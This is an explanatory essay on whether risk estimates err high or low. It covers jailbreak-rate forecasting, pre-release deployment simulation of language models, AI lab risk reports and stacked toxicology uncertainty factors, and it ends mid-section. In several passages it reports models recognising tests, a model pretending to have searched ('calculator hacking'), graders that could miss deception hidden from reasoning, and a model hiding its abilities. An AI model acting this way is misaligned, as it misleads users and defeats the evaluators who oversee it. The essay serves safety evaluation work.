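The simplest forecast starts from a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

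| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

This bound errs high by design. If a model really fails once in a billion queries, 30,000 clean trials give a bound 100,000 times too high. As long as real queries resemble the trials, the method gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. But it can't distinguish a very safe model from a fairly dangerous one. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries would pass all 30,000 trials about three times in four, and then fail about 10,000 times in a billion queries.

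### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than checking one reply, since a single refusal is consistent with a chance of 1% or one in a million. They could have estimated the probability by sampling a great many replies, but in most of their experiments they calculated the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation.

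They then convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

score = −log(−log *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. Under that assumption, if they plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score against the score itself, the points at the top end lie roughly on a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts, they read off the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

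This invented example draws the line through two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10^−4. From 1 prompt in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 100,000 prompts will work about once in 60 tries, although none of the test prompts worked more than about once in 10,000.

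The forecast is sensitive to luck in the test. If the top 0.1% had come out about three times higher by chance, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 6.4%, compared with 0.3% if it had come out three times lower.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on four models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Their average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), and the baseline's was about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude).

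The baseline did much worse when the researchers forecast how many prompts would work reliably instead of how well the worst one would work. Its average error rose to 3.7 orders of magnitude, while their own method's fell to 0.8. They attribute the gap to the baseline moderately underestimating the most dangerous prompts, which caused it to severely underestimate how common such prompts were.

A smaller and more realistic experiment used complete replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It looked at cases where a deployment prompt worked more than half the time but no test prompt did. The forecasts gave warning in 75% of these cases and missed the rest, while the test results alone would have given no warning in any of them.

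When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which of two models should generate attack prompts, they noticed a slight overestimate that grew as they extrapolated further. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. A developer who forecasts from 1,000 prompts to a billion extrapolates by a factor of a million, so her forecast could be much too high. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they have not tested it there because checking the forecast would take millions to billions of prompts.

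### Whether 34% is too cautious

A 95% upper bound should be too low 5% of the time, and a median should be too low half the time. Forecasts that are too low 34% of the time fall between the two. Whether they are too high or too low on average depends on how large the errors are.

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude with 34% of forecasts too low implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 90. At that spread, the forecasts would be far below the mean.

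But the errors don't seem to follow that curve. If they did, a spread this wide would put only about 36% of forecasts within a factor of ten of the truth, and Jones and colleagues report 72%. If the spread and the 72% describe the same forecasts, most were fairly close and the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses may not matter, because the average error was below 0.02 when measured as the difference between the forecast and true probabilities. A thousandfold miss could be a forecast of one in a trillion for a prompt that works once in a billion tries.

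The mean depends mostly on the few prompts that turned out to be really dangerous. To find out whether the method is too cautious on average, the researchers would have to compare the average forecast with the average outcome.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has checked a different method against what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with users' conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or inventing search results. The share of replies flagged for each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run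 the same grader on its real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. Across three releases and 20 categories, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

Neither figure measures whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The correlation would have been perfect even if every forecast had been exactly ten times too low. The researchers' usual error measure divides the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half the actual rate scores the same as a forecast of double.

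For GPT-5.4, the forecasts for individual categories erred low more often than high, with 12 too low, seven too high and one exact. No forecast was more than about 1.5 times the real rate, but five were less than half of it. Williams and colleagues also give rates for nine kinds of harmful content in all three releases. The totals below add up those nine rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Release | Forecasts too low | Forecasts too high | Total forecast | Total observed |
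|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7 | 2 | 182 | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 | 141 | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 2 | 208 | 274 |

The forecast totals were between 22% and 37% too low. The largest overestimate was by a factor of 1.7 and the largest underestimate by a factor of 4. The sample is small, and different kinds of harmful content may well rise and fall together, so the forecasts for the next release could be too high. Still, these forecasts included no deliberate caution, and a developer who wanted the totals to be right on average would have had to raise them.

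The forecast was furthest off for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause seems to have been that the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use, such as working tools. The researchers measured the effect of this separately by having GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations, and they estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without it.

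### Against last month's rate

It takes much less work to forecast that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model. Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that their simulation would beat this forecast. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. For calculator hacking, the previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been too low by a factor of three, while the simulation's estimate was too low by a factor of 21.

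The simulation was more useful when rates had changed. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its estimate was more accurate than the old rate. Over all three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large. A board deciding on a release probably cares more about these changes than about categories that stay the same.

For this comparison the researchers used a scoring rule that, unlike their usual measure, treats high and low forecasts differently. If the true rate *q* is small and the forecast is *p*, the penalty is close to

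*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + *p* − *q*.

The penalty is about 1.4*q* for a forecast ten times too low and about 6.7*q* for one ten times too high. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate still gets her best expected score by reporting the mean, the figure that Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted, so the larger penalty for high forecasts gives her no reason to go below it. Under the usual measure, if her uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, she does best by reporting the median, which is lower than the mean. A developer who trains her staff to do well on that measure will therefore encourage estimates that are too low on average.

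A forecast can't score better on either measure by predicting something that never appears in the sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it, although a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, or nearly 30,000 times in a billion. Even that assumes their search finds anything that occurs ten or more times in the sample.

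### What pushes a test result up or down

Testing on hard prompts usually gives a failure rate far above the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on graphic violence in 17% of its replies to the relevant prompts, but in 14 of 100,000 replies in ordinary use, so the test rate was more than 1,200 times higher. The test rate was about 330 times higher for harassment and about 60 times higher for sexual content.

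Even tests on hard prompts can underestimate how often a model fails. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard prompts was zero for both extremism and help with non-violent crime, but its real replies contained 4.6 cases of extremism and 11.4 cases of help with non-violent crime per 100,000. If a company collects prompts that made old models fail and trains new models to resist them, tests on those prompts may measure how well it fixed old weaknesses.

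Weak elicitation lowers risk estimates, as Collman and colleagues argued. Searching harder for failures usually helps, but Jones and colleagues note that it can still make estimates too high or too low. Testers may find a failure so rare that it will never occur in practice, or search among the wrong kinds of attack and miss a failure that will.

Estimates can also be too low because models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. In tests for scheming and cheating, the model being tested reasoned explicitly that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replaying conversations removes most of the clues, and brought all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness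 to within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real use. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but a monitor that read the model's reasoning judged that thoughts of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in the replayed conversations.

Faulty graders can make a forecast too high or too low. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000. It will report about 11 failures per 100,000, which is 11 times the true rate. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses half the real failures will report half the true rate. When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can outweigh the misses, unless people check the flagged replies. Williams and colleagues' comparison can't detect either problem, because the same graders measured both the forecast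 and the outcome. Williams and colleagues also warn that their graders depend on reading the model's reasoning to catch deception. If future models learn to keep signs of deception out of their reasoning, the graders will miss more failures.

Changes in how people use a model can raise or lower its failure rate. In a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Forecasts based on older conversations are also less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Attackers change their prompts in response to the model's defences, so a forecast that ignores this will tend to be too low.

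A developer may also assume that a safeguard is working when it isn't. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic discovered its filters against bioweapons misuse had been off for 11 months in a system used by contractors, a lapse that covered 133 million exchanges. The company then revised its February risk assessment upward. The mistake was about which protections were in place, so more test prompts would not have corrected the assessment.

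The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists four limitations. The company's models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. At least three of these would make the true risk higher than the estimate, and the other, a sudden change in abilities, is also mainly a worry about missing a danger. People who list limitations tend to think first of what could go wrong, so the list is weak evidence about which error is more common. But it does suggest that the company doesn't regard its estimate as an upper bound.

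### How a company sums up its own evidence

A company can also introduce bias when it turns its evidence into a public statement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI speeding up the company's own research, which leaves less time to notice and fix dangers. It found the conclusion about the size of the speedup inadequately supported and treated a survey of staff as weak evidence.

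By August, Anthropic had a numerical threshold for calling progress dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

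According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

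The public statement was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but it understated the speed-up by leaving out how close that estimate was to the threshold of two. METR's estimate for October was about two, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If a forecaster has a median of 1.97 and a 90% range of about 1.3 to 3, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 48%. Anthropic believed its estimate leaned high, which would lower that chance somewhat. Even so, a reader told "not yet" would probably assume a much smaller chance.

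In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators write that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. They add that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thought the company had probably crossed it already.

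Outside forecasters had also guessed low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Greenblatt had no product to sell, so forecasts can be too low even without a commercial motive.

Anthropic's August report raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As of 1989, by contrast, every proposed revision to the EPA's risk estimates had lowered them. The two records aren't quite comparable, because a chemical's toxicity doesn't change between assessments, while an AI company's models become more capable between reports. One of Anthropic's increases corrected an earlier estimate to account for missing bioweapons filters. The other, from "very low"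 to "low" for misalignment, may partly reflect newer models, in which case the February estimate could have been right when Anthropic made it and too low six months later.

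## Whether stacked margins overstate the risk

Critics of conservative estimates object to stacking more than to any single cautious choice, because modest-looking steps can multiply into a large exaggeration. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, doubling each of five factors overstates the mean 32-fold. They also cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. The analysts compared rat with mouse data, conversion to human doses by weight with conversion by surface area, and straight-line extrapolation to low doses with curved extrapolation. Their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest, and the EPA's usual procedure would have given the highest.

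### Multiplying factors of ten

Suppose a toxicologist divides a dose by 10 for each of *n* gaps in the evidence. The factor actually needed for each gap varies from chemical to chemical, with a median of 1, and exceeds 10 for only 5% of chemicals. Each factor of 10 is then a 95% upper bound, and together they divide the dose by 10^*n*.

To find the 95% bound on the product of the true ratios, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If each ratio is lognormal, its natural logarithm follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so

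1.645 × *s* = ln 10.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of *n* logarithms has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*. Its 95th percentile is

1.645 × *s*√*n* = √*n* × ln 10,

and the 95th percentile of the product is therefore 10^√*n*.

| Factors | Stacked value | Joint 95th percentile | Chance that the truth exceeds the stacked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
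| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 172 | 1 in 8,500 |

With four factors, the stacked value is 100 times the 95% bound and about 200 times the mean. The stack is too high because independent ratios are rarely all high for the same chemical. Still, the true value exceeds a stack of two factors 1 time in 100, more often than the 1 in 400 you get by multiplying two 5% chances, because one very large ratio can make up for a smaller one.

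The result doesn't depend much on the lognormal curve. *Theoretical basis for how assessment factors should be combined in risk assessments* (2013), a report for the UK Food Standards Agency (FSA), repeats the calculation with five other curves and four levels of confidence. For four factors, the joint bound ranges from 42 to 350, still far below 10,000.

### Margins that correct for a known difference

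A factor of 10 often includes a correction for a difference that assessors expect, such as the roughly fourfold difference in dose between rats and people. Stacking doesn't exaggerate that part, because expected differences really do multiply. If each ratio has a median of *m* and a 95th percentile of 10, the joint 95th percentile is

*m*^*n* × (10/*m*)^√*n*.

The FSA report gives the results for several medians.

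| Median of each ratio | Joint bound, two factors | Joint bound, four factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 |
| 2 | 39 | 400 |
| 5 | 67 | 2,500 |
| 9 | 94 | 8,100 |
| Stacked value | 100 | 10,000 |

A regulator who read only the first row might reduce the combined divisor for every set of four factors from 10,000 to 100. If the typical ratio were 5, the typical product of four ratios would be 625, so a divisor of 100 would be too small for most chemicals.

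### Factors that are high together

Stacking gives the right answer if the ratios are perfectly correlated, so that a chemical with a high ratio for one gap has an equally high ratio for all the others. The risk analyst Roger Cooke argued in 2010 that anyone who multiplies fixed factors implicitly assumes this. The FSA report accepts his mathematics but not all his conclusions. Assessors choose round numbers and often want a limit that is safe enough rather than exactly at the 95th percentile, so we can infer little about what they believe from the fact that they multiply.

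Between independence and perfect correlation, the answer changes gradually. If every pair of logarithms has a correlation of *r*, the joint 95th percentile for ratios with a median of 1 is

10^√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*).

For four factors, this gives 100 when the correlation *r* is 0, about 340 when it is 0.2, and about 1,450 when it is 0.5. Even at 0.5, the stacked value of 10,000 is about seven times too high.

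Correlations can also be negative, as when researchers use the same measurement to calculate two ratios. If they overestimate the dose that animals can tolerate for a lifetime, the ratio of the short-study dose to the lifetime dose will be too small, and the ratio of the animal dose to the human dose will be too large. These errors offset each other, so an assessor who treats the ratios as independent will overstate their combined spread.

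If an assessor multiplies 95% upper bounds on two ratios without knowing how the ratios depend on each other, the chance that the true product exceeds her result could be anything from almost zero to 10%. In the worst case, each ratio is just below its bound whenever the other exceeds its own, and the combined bound is then less reliable than either original bound, which had a 5% chance of being exceeded.

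### When the stack falls below the mean

In a footnote to his National Academies appendix, Finkel replies to the charge of "cascading conservatism" that a 95th percentile may not be cautious at all. The mean of a lognormal quantity exceeds its 95th percentile when *s*, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, is above 3.29, which corresponds to uncertainty of a factor of about 27. An assessor who multiplies several such 95th percentiles falls further below the mean with each one. If *s* is 4, for example, each 95th percentile is about a quarter of the mean. The product of four of them, for independent quantities, is about 1/290 of the mean of the combined estimate, even though the true value exceeds that product only about once in 2,000 cases.

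The mathematics is correct, but few uncertainties are that wide. With a standard error of a factor of 27, the top of the 90% range is 50,000 times the bottom. In WHO's typical cases, the same ratio for the whole safe dose was at most 283. Finkel's condition is more plausible for a chemical's power to cause cancer, where he put the spread from sampling error alone at up to five orders of magnitude. Even there, the high mean comes from an extreme tail that no data can confirm. For the factors of 10 in the first table, the 95th percentile is nearly four times the mean, so each added factor makes the stack more cautious by either measure.

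Finkel also conceded part of the critics' case. He wrote that the EPA tended to describe its estimates as 95th percentile upper bounds, even though they combined several such bounds and might be more conservative. He wanted the agency to correct the description.

### How far toxicology's factors overshoot

Stacks of three or more factors are common. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* reports that Japanese assessors used a total factor of 1,000 for 21 of 46 limits and 3,000 for another three.

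Swartout, Price and colleagues (1998) tested stacked margins by simulation in *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose (Probabilistic RfD)*. They gave all five of the EPA's uncertainty factors the same lognormal distribution, shifted to start at 1, and found that the usual totals differed from the joint upper bounds by a factor of two to four. In their 1997 draft, the distribution has a median of 3.16 and a 95th percentile of 10, and each result is an average over ten runs of 100,000 random draws.

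| Factors | EPA's usual total | Joint 95th percentile | Joint 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 51 | 104 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 234 | 544 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 1,040 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,440 | 12,700 |

The overshoot is much smaller than in the first table because a median of 3.16 treats much of each factor as an expected difference. The EPA had also stopped multiplying the factors in full, and its usual total for four was 3,000 rather than 10,000. Every total except the one for three factors is close to the 99th percentile. But the researchers chose the median mainly because assessors often use 3 as a reduced factor, and the draft describes this choice as its least well-supported assumption. Moving the median between 2 and 4 changes the joint bound for four factors by more than 50% in either direction.

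In *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, Gaylor and Kodell (2000) used measured ratios instead. The medians below come from the FSA report's description of their inputs, and the 95th percentiles follow from the curves they fitted.

| Gap | Median ratio | 95th percentile | Usual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOAEL to NOAEL | 3.5 | 9.4 | 10 |
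| Short study to lifetime exposure | 1.7 | 29 | 10 |
| Average to sensitive humans | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Animals to humans | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| All four, if independent | 5.9 | 770 | 10,000 |

Three of the four factors are too small to cover 95% of chemicals, but their product is 13 times larger than necessary. Gaylor and Kodell therefore suggested a "Rule of 3s", which uses 33 for one factor, 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four. For two factors, this is the same as the traditional hundredfold margin. A regulator who kept the factors of 10 and corrected only the multiplication, using the first table's joint bound of 100 for all four, would have far too small a margin, because the excess from multiplying partly makes up for the undersized factors.

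These data are weak evidence about people. According to Martin and colleagues, the figures for human sensitivity come from 490 lethality tests on rats, and the comparison between species from a database of aquatic animals. The FSA report reanalysed the evidence for all four ratios, using different curves for some of them and allowing for the small samples. It also found that single factors of 10 mostly fell short of the 95th percentile. The combined factor of 10,000 reached about the 97th percentile, compared with about the 99.4th on Gaylor and Kodell's figures, and probably covered at least 90% of chemicals.

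On this evidence, stacks of three or four factors of 10 usually overshoot a 95% bound, though perhaps only slightly. There is little evidence that a stack of two does. Martin and colleagues themselves estimate that a stack of two, which gives a factor of 100, is too small for 15–20% of chemicals when the limit comes from a rat study.

### Stacks of exposure assumptions

Assessors also make cautious assumptions about how much of a chemical people take in. In the US Superfund programme for cleaning up contaminated land, the EPA wanted the remaining cancer risk to be between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, with no more than 5–10% of exposed people facing a risk above its goal. The consultants Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that following the agency's own instructions gave far more protection than this. Suppose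 an assessor multiplies how much soil people swallow, how contaminated it is and how many years they live nearby, using the 95th percentile of each. If the three are independent and equally variable, only about 0.2% of people (1 in 460) will have an exposure above the result, compared with the 5–10% that the EPA was willing to accept.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, calls this effect "creeping safety". Its size depends on the number of inputs, how uncertain each one is relative to the others, and which percentile the assessor uses.

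*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways of measuring compounding conservatism. One divides the stacked estimate by the value at the intended percentile of the full distribution, and the other finds the percentile that the stacked estimate actually reaches. Four equal factors of 10 and four of 1.5 both reach the 99.95th percentile, but the first set overshoots the joint 95th percentile by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 2.25. Critics who quote only the percentile can therefore make a small exaggeration seem very large.

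Cullen applied both measures to five published simulations and found that compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others. Compounding can be slight when one uncertainty is much larger than the rest. If one factor of 100 accompanies three of 1.5, the stacked margin is 338 and the joint bound is 105, so most of the caution comes from the large factor.

Some inputs to a risk assessment add no caution. *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Hougaard Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, EFSA, October 2026) distinguishes default values such as body weight, which are meant to be typical, from uncertainty factors, which tend to be conservative. A critic who counts every assumption as another margin will overestimate the combined margin.

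### Comparisons with human data

Simulations can show that stacked margins are more cautious together than separately, but testing whether the final estimate is too high requires human data. In *Correlation between carcinogenic potency of chemicals in animals and humans*, Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988) compared animal-based estimates of how strongly 23 chemicals cause cancer with estimates from studies of exposed people. Almost all of the many methods they used to analyse the animal data gave results that agreed well with the human estimates, with correlations as high as 0.9.

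But the correlation could be high even if every estimate were ten times too high. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) notes that the animal and human rankings agreed well but that predictions of the size of the human risk had substantial errors. Elsewhere, the National Research Council puts the possible error in such predictions at 100-fold or more. The comparison also used the dose that gives cancer to about a quarter of those exposed, so it tests the extrapolation from animals to people but not the extrapolation to low doses, where critics think the EPA's straight line exaggerates risk most.

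Risk estimates based on animal studies can also be checked against studies of exposed workers. A study that finds no extra cancers limits how dangerous the chemical could be, though it can't show that the chemical is harmless, and an animal-based estimate above that limit is probably too high. Finkel recommended that the EPA use such checks, and thought the few available suggested that its estimates were not markedly conservative. His opponents pointed to individual cautious assumptions that seemed to compound. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with outcomes, but there were too few comparisons to settle the matter.

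For harms other than cancer, *Using Human Data to Develop Risk Values* (Dourson and Erdreich, 2001) compared limits derived from human studies with limits for the same chemicals derived from animal studies. The human-based limit was stricter in 36% of the comparisons, and more than three times stricter in 23%, even though an assessor with human data can usually drop the factor of 10 applied to animal data. Critics of industry-funded tests on volunteers had suspected that companies wanted the tests in order to obtain looser limits.

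If the animal-based limits nearly always erred on the safe side, stricter human-based limits should have been rare. But the human-based limits have uncertainty factors of their own, and a human study may measure a subtler effect than an animal study does, so these limits aren't the true safe doses. The result is good evidence against assuming that animal-based limits are always stricter than necessary, but it doesn't show how often they are too lax.

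### Harms outside the stack

Defenders of stacked margins reply that assessments leave out harms, and that the extra caution makes up for them. One common omission is a route of exposure. The National Academies give the example of mercury from a smokestack. People nearby may inhale it, but they may face a greater risk from eating contaminated fish from a local lake.

The factor of 100 also leaves out the combined effect of several chemicals, which regulators stopped counting as part of it decades ago. Some still argue that the factor is large enough to cover mixtures, since chemicals that each have no effect should have none together. Martin and colleagues object that this holds only for chemicals that act independently, and that experiments in mammals fit a different rule, *dose addition*, under which the doses behave like portions of a single chemical. If 100 similar chemicals are each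 present at a hundredth of the dose that did no harm in animals, they add up to that dose and use up the entire margin.

The allowance for sensitive people may also be too small for some of them. A review of 60 compounds in healthy adults implies that about 9,000 people in a million differ from the average by more than the factor of 3.2 that assessors allow for absorption and clearance. Some of these people will still be safe because another of the stacked margins is larger than they need, which is the benefit that defenders of surplus caution claim for it.

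However, the surplus doesn't reliably match the omissions. Assessors add factors when studies are missing, so the surplus is large for poorly studied chemicals and small or absent for well-studied ones. Poorly studied chemicals may well have more undiscovered harms, but the amount of testing on rats has no obvious connection with whether a chemical also reaches people through fish, or whether they take in 20 similar chemicals. Stacking therefore protects people against omissions only in some cases, and nobody can tell which from the size of the stack.

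### Four margins for an AI model

Stacking is a problem in engineering too. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, a guide from the British nuclear industry, describes over-conservatism as relatively common. One symptom it lists is a safety case that identifies many shortfalls at one plant when a similar or more hazardous plant elsewhere has few or none.

The same thing could happen with an AI model. In an invented example, a developer's tests suggest a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model's help will enable a serious attack. Her board's limit is 1 in 100. She thinks the tests may have missed four things, and gives each a lognormal multiplier.

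| Reason the tests may be too low | Median multiplier | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 2 | 10 |
| Attackers more skilled than the testers | 1 | 5 |
| Safeguards that fail more often than in tests | 1 | 10 |
| Capability gains after release | 2 | 6 |

If she multiplies the upper bounds of the four judgments, she gets 3,000. That makes the risk 3% a year, three times the limit, so she holds the model back. If she instead combines the distributions and treats them as independent, the joint 95% bound is about 120, or 0.12% a year, so she releases it.

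The multipliers are not independent, however. Skilled attackers are the most likely to break the safeguards, so if attackers are better than she expects, the safeguards will probably fail more often too. Weak elicitation and attacker skill are also related, since both depend on how much better someone else can prompt the model than her testers did. And new prompting methods and tools may improve a model more after release if it has a lot of undiscovered ability.

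| Assumed relationship | Joint 95% multiplier | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 120 | 0.12% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within those three pairs | 340 | 0.34% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between all pairs | 780 | 0.78% |
| Perfect correlation, the same as stacking | 3,000 | 3% |

The model passes unless the correlation between all pairs is above about 0.6. Nobody has the data to measure that correlation, so the board would have to judge whether it could be that high. If the model could recognise tests and hide its abilities, that would be a reason to think so, because testers would underestimate both what it can do and how often its safeguards fail.

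The stack may also be too high because she counted the same gap twice. If she decides that her margins for elicitation and safeguards already allow for skilled attackers, she can drop the separate multiplier of 5. Even the plain stack then falls to 600, or 0.6% a year, and the model passes.

Her four multipliers still leave out some possibilities, such as a safeguard being off without anyone noticing, as happened with Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening and would multiply the risk by 100. If all five factors are independent, the mean multiplier rises from about 35 to about 100, and the joint 95% bound from about 120 to about 160. The old stack of 3,000 would have covered this by accident, but it would also have stopped a model whose safeguards were working.

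An evaluator could avoid some of the guesswork in combining margins by measuring several gaps together. If she hires skilled attackers to spend a few weeks on the complete system with its safeguards running, their success rate will reflect elicitation, skill and safeguard failure at once, including any correlation among them. She would still need a margin for attackers better than the ones she hired and another for capability gains after release, but would have two margins to combine instead of four.

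## How much worse it is to miss a danger than to overstate one

A developer who has combined her margins into one 95% bound still has to explain why she chose 95% rather than 80%, or the mean. The right choice depends on how much worse it is to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it, and on what she will use the estimate for. A high percentile can be exactly right for deciding how much protection to buy, but the mean is usually enough if she only has to decide whether to release the model.

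### Choosing an amount of protection

Suppose a company has to book reviewers before a release, to check the conversations that its filters flag. It doesn't know how many hours of reviewing it will need. Each hour that it books but doesn't use wastes an amount *o*, and each hour that it needs but hasn't booked does harm worth *u*. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the need turns out to be at most *x* hours. If the company has already booked *x* hours, one more will be wasted with probability *F*(*x*) and useful with probability 1 − *F*(*x*). It should keep adding hours as long as

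*u* × (1 − *F*(*x*)) > *o* × *F*(*x*),

and stop when the two sides are equal, which happens at

*F*(*x*) = *u* / (*u* + *o*).

If being an hour short is 19 times as bad as having an hour unused, the best number of hours to provide is the 95th percentile of the need, because 19/20 is 95%. A ratio of 3 to 1 gives the 75th percentile, and 99 to 1 gives the 99th. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) uses the same rule for people who rely on weather forecasts, such as grid operators deciding how much reserve power to hold.

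In the table, each unused hour wastes $20 and each missing hour causes $380 of harm. The number of hours needed follows a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1,000 hours and a standard error of a factor of 2.7.

| What the company books | Hours | Expected cost of booking too few or too many |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000 | $342,000 |
| Mean | 1,649 | $253,000 |
| 95th percentile | 5,180 | $138,000 |
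| Twice the 95th percentile | 10,361 | $194,000 |

The last row shows what happens if a manager doubles the figure for safety, not knowing that it is already a 95th percentile.

If missing a danger and overstating one are equally bad, the rule gives the median, even when the mean is much higher. Finkel's argument that a risk-neutral decision maker needs at least the mean applies to a different kind of decision.

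### Deciding whether to release

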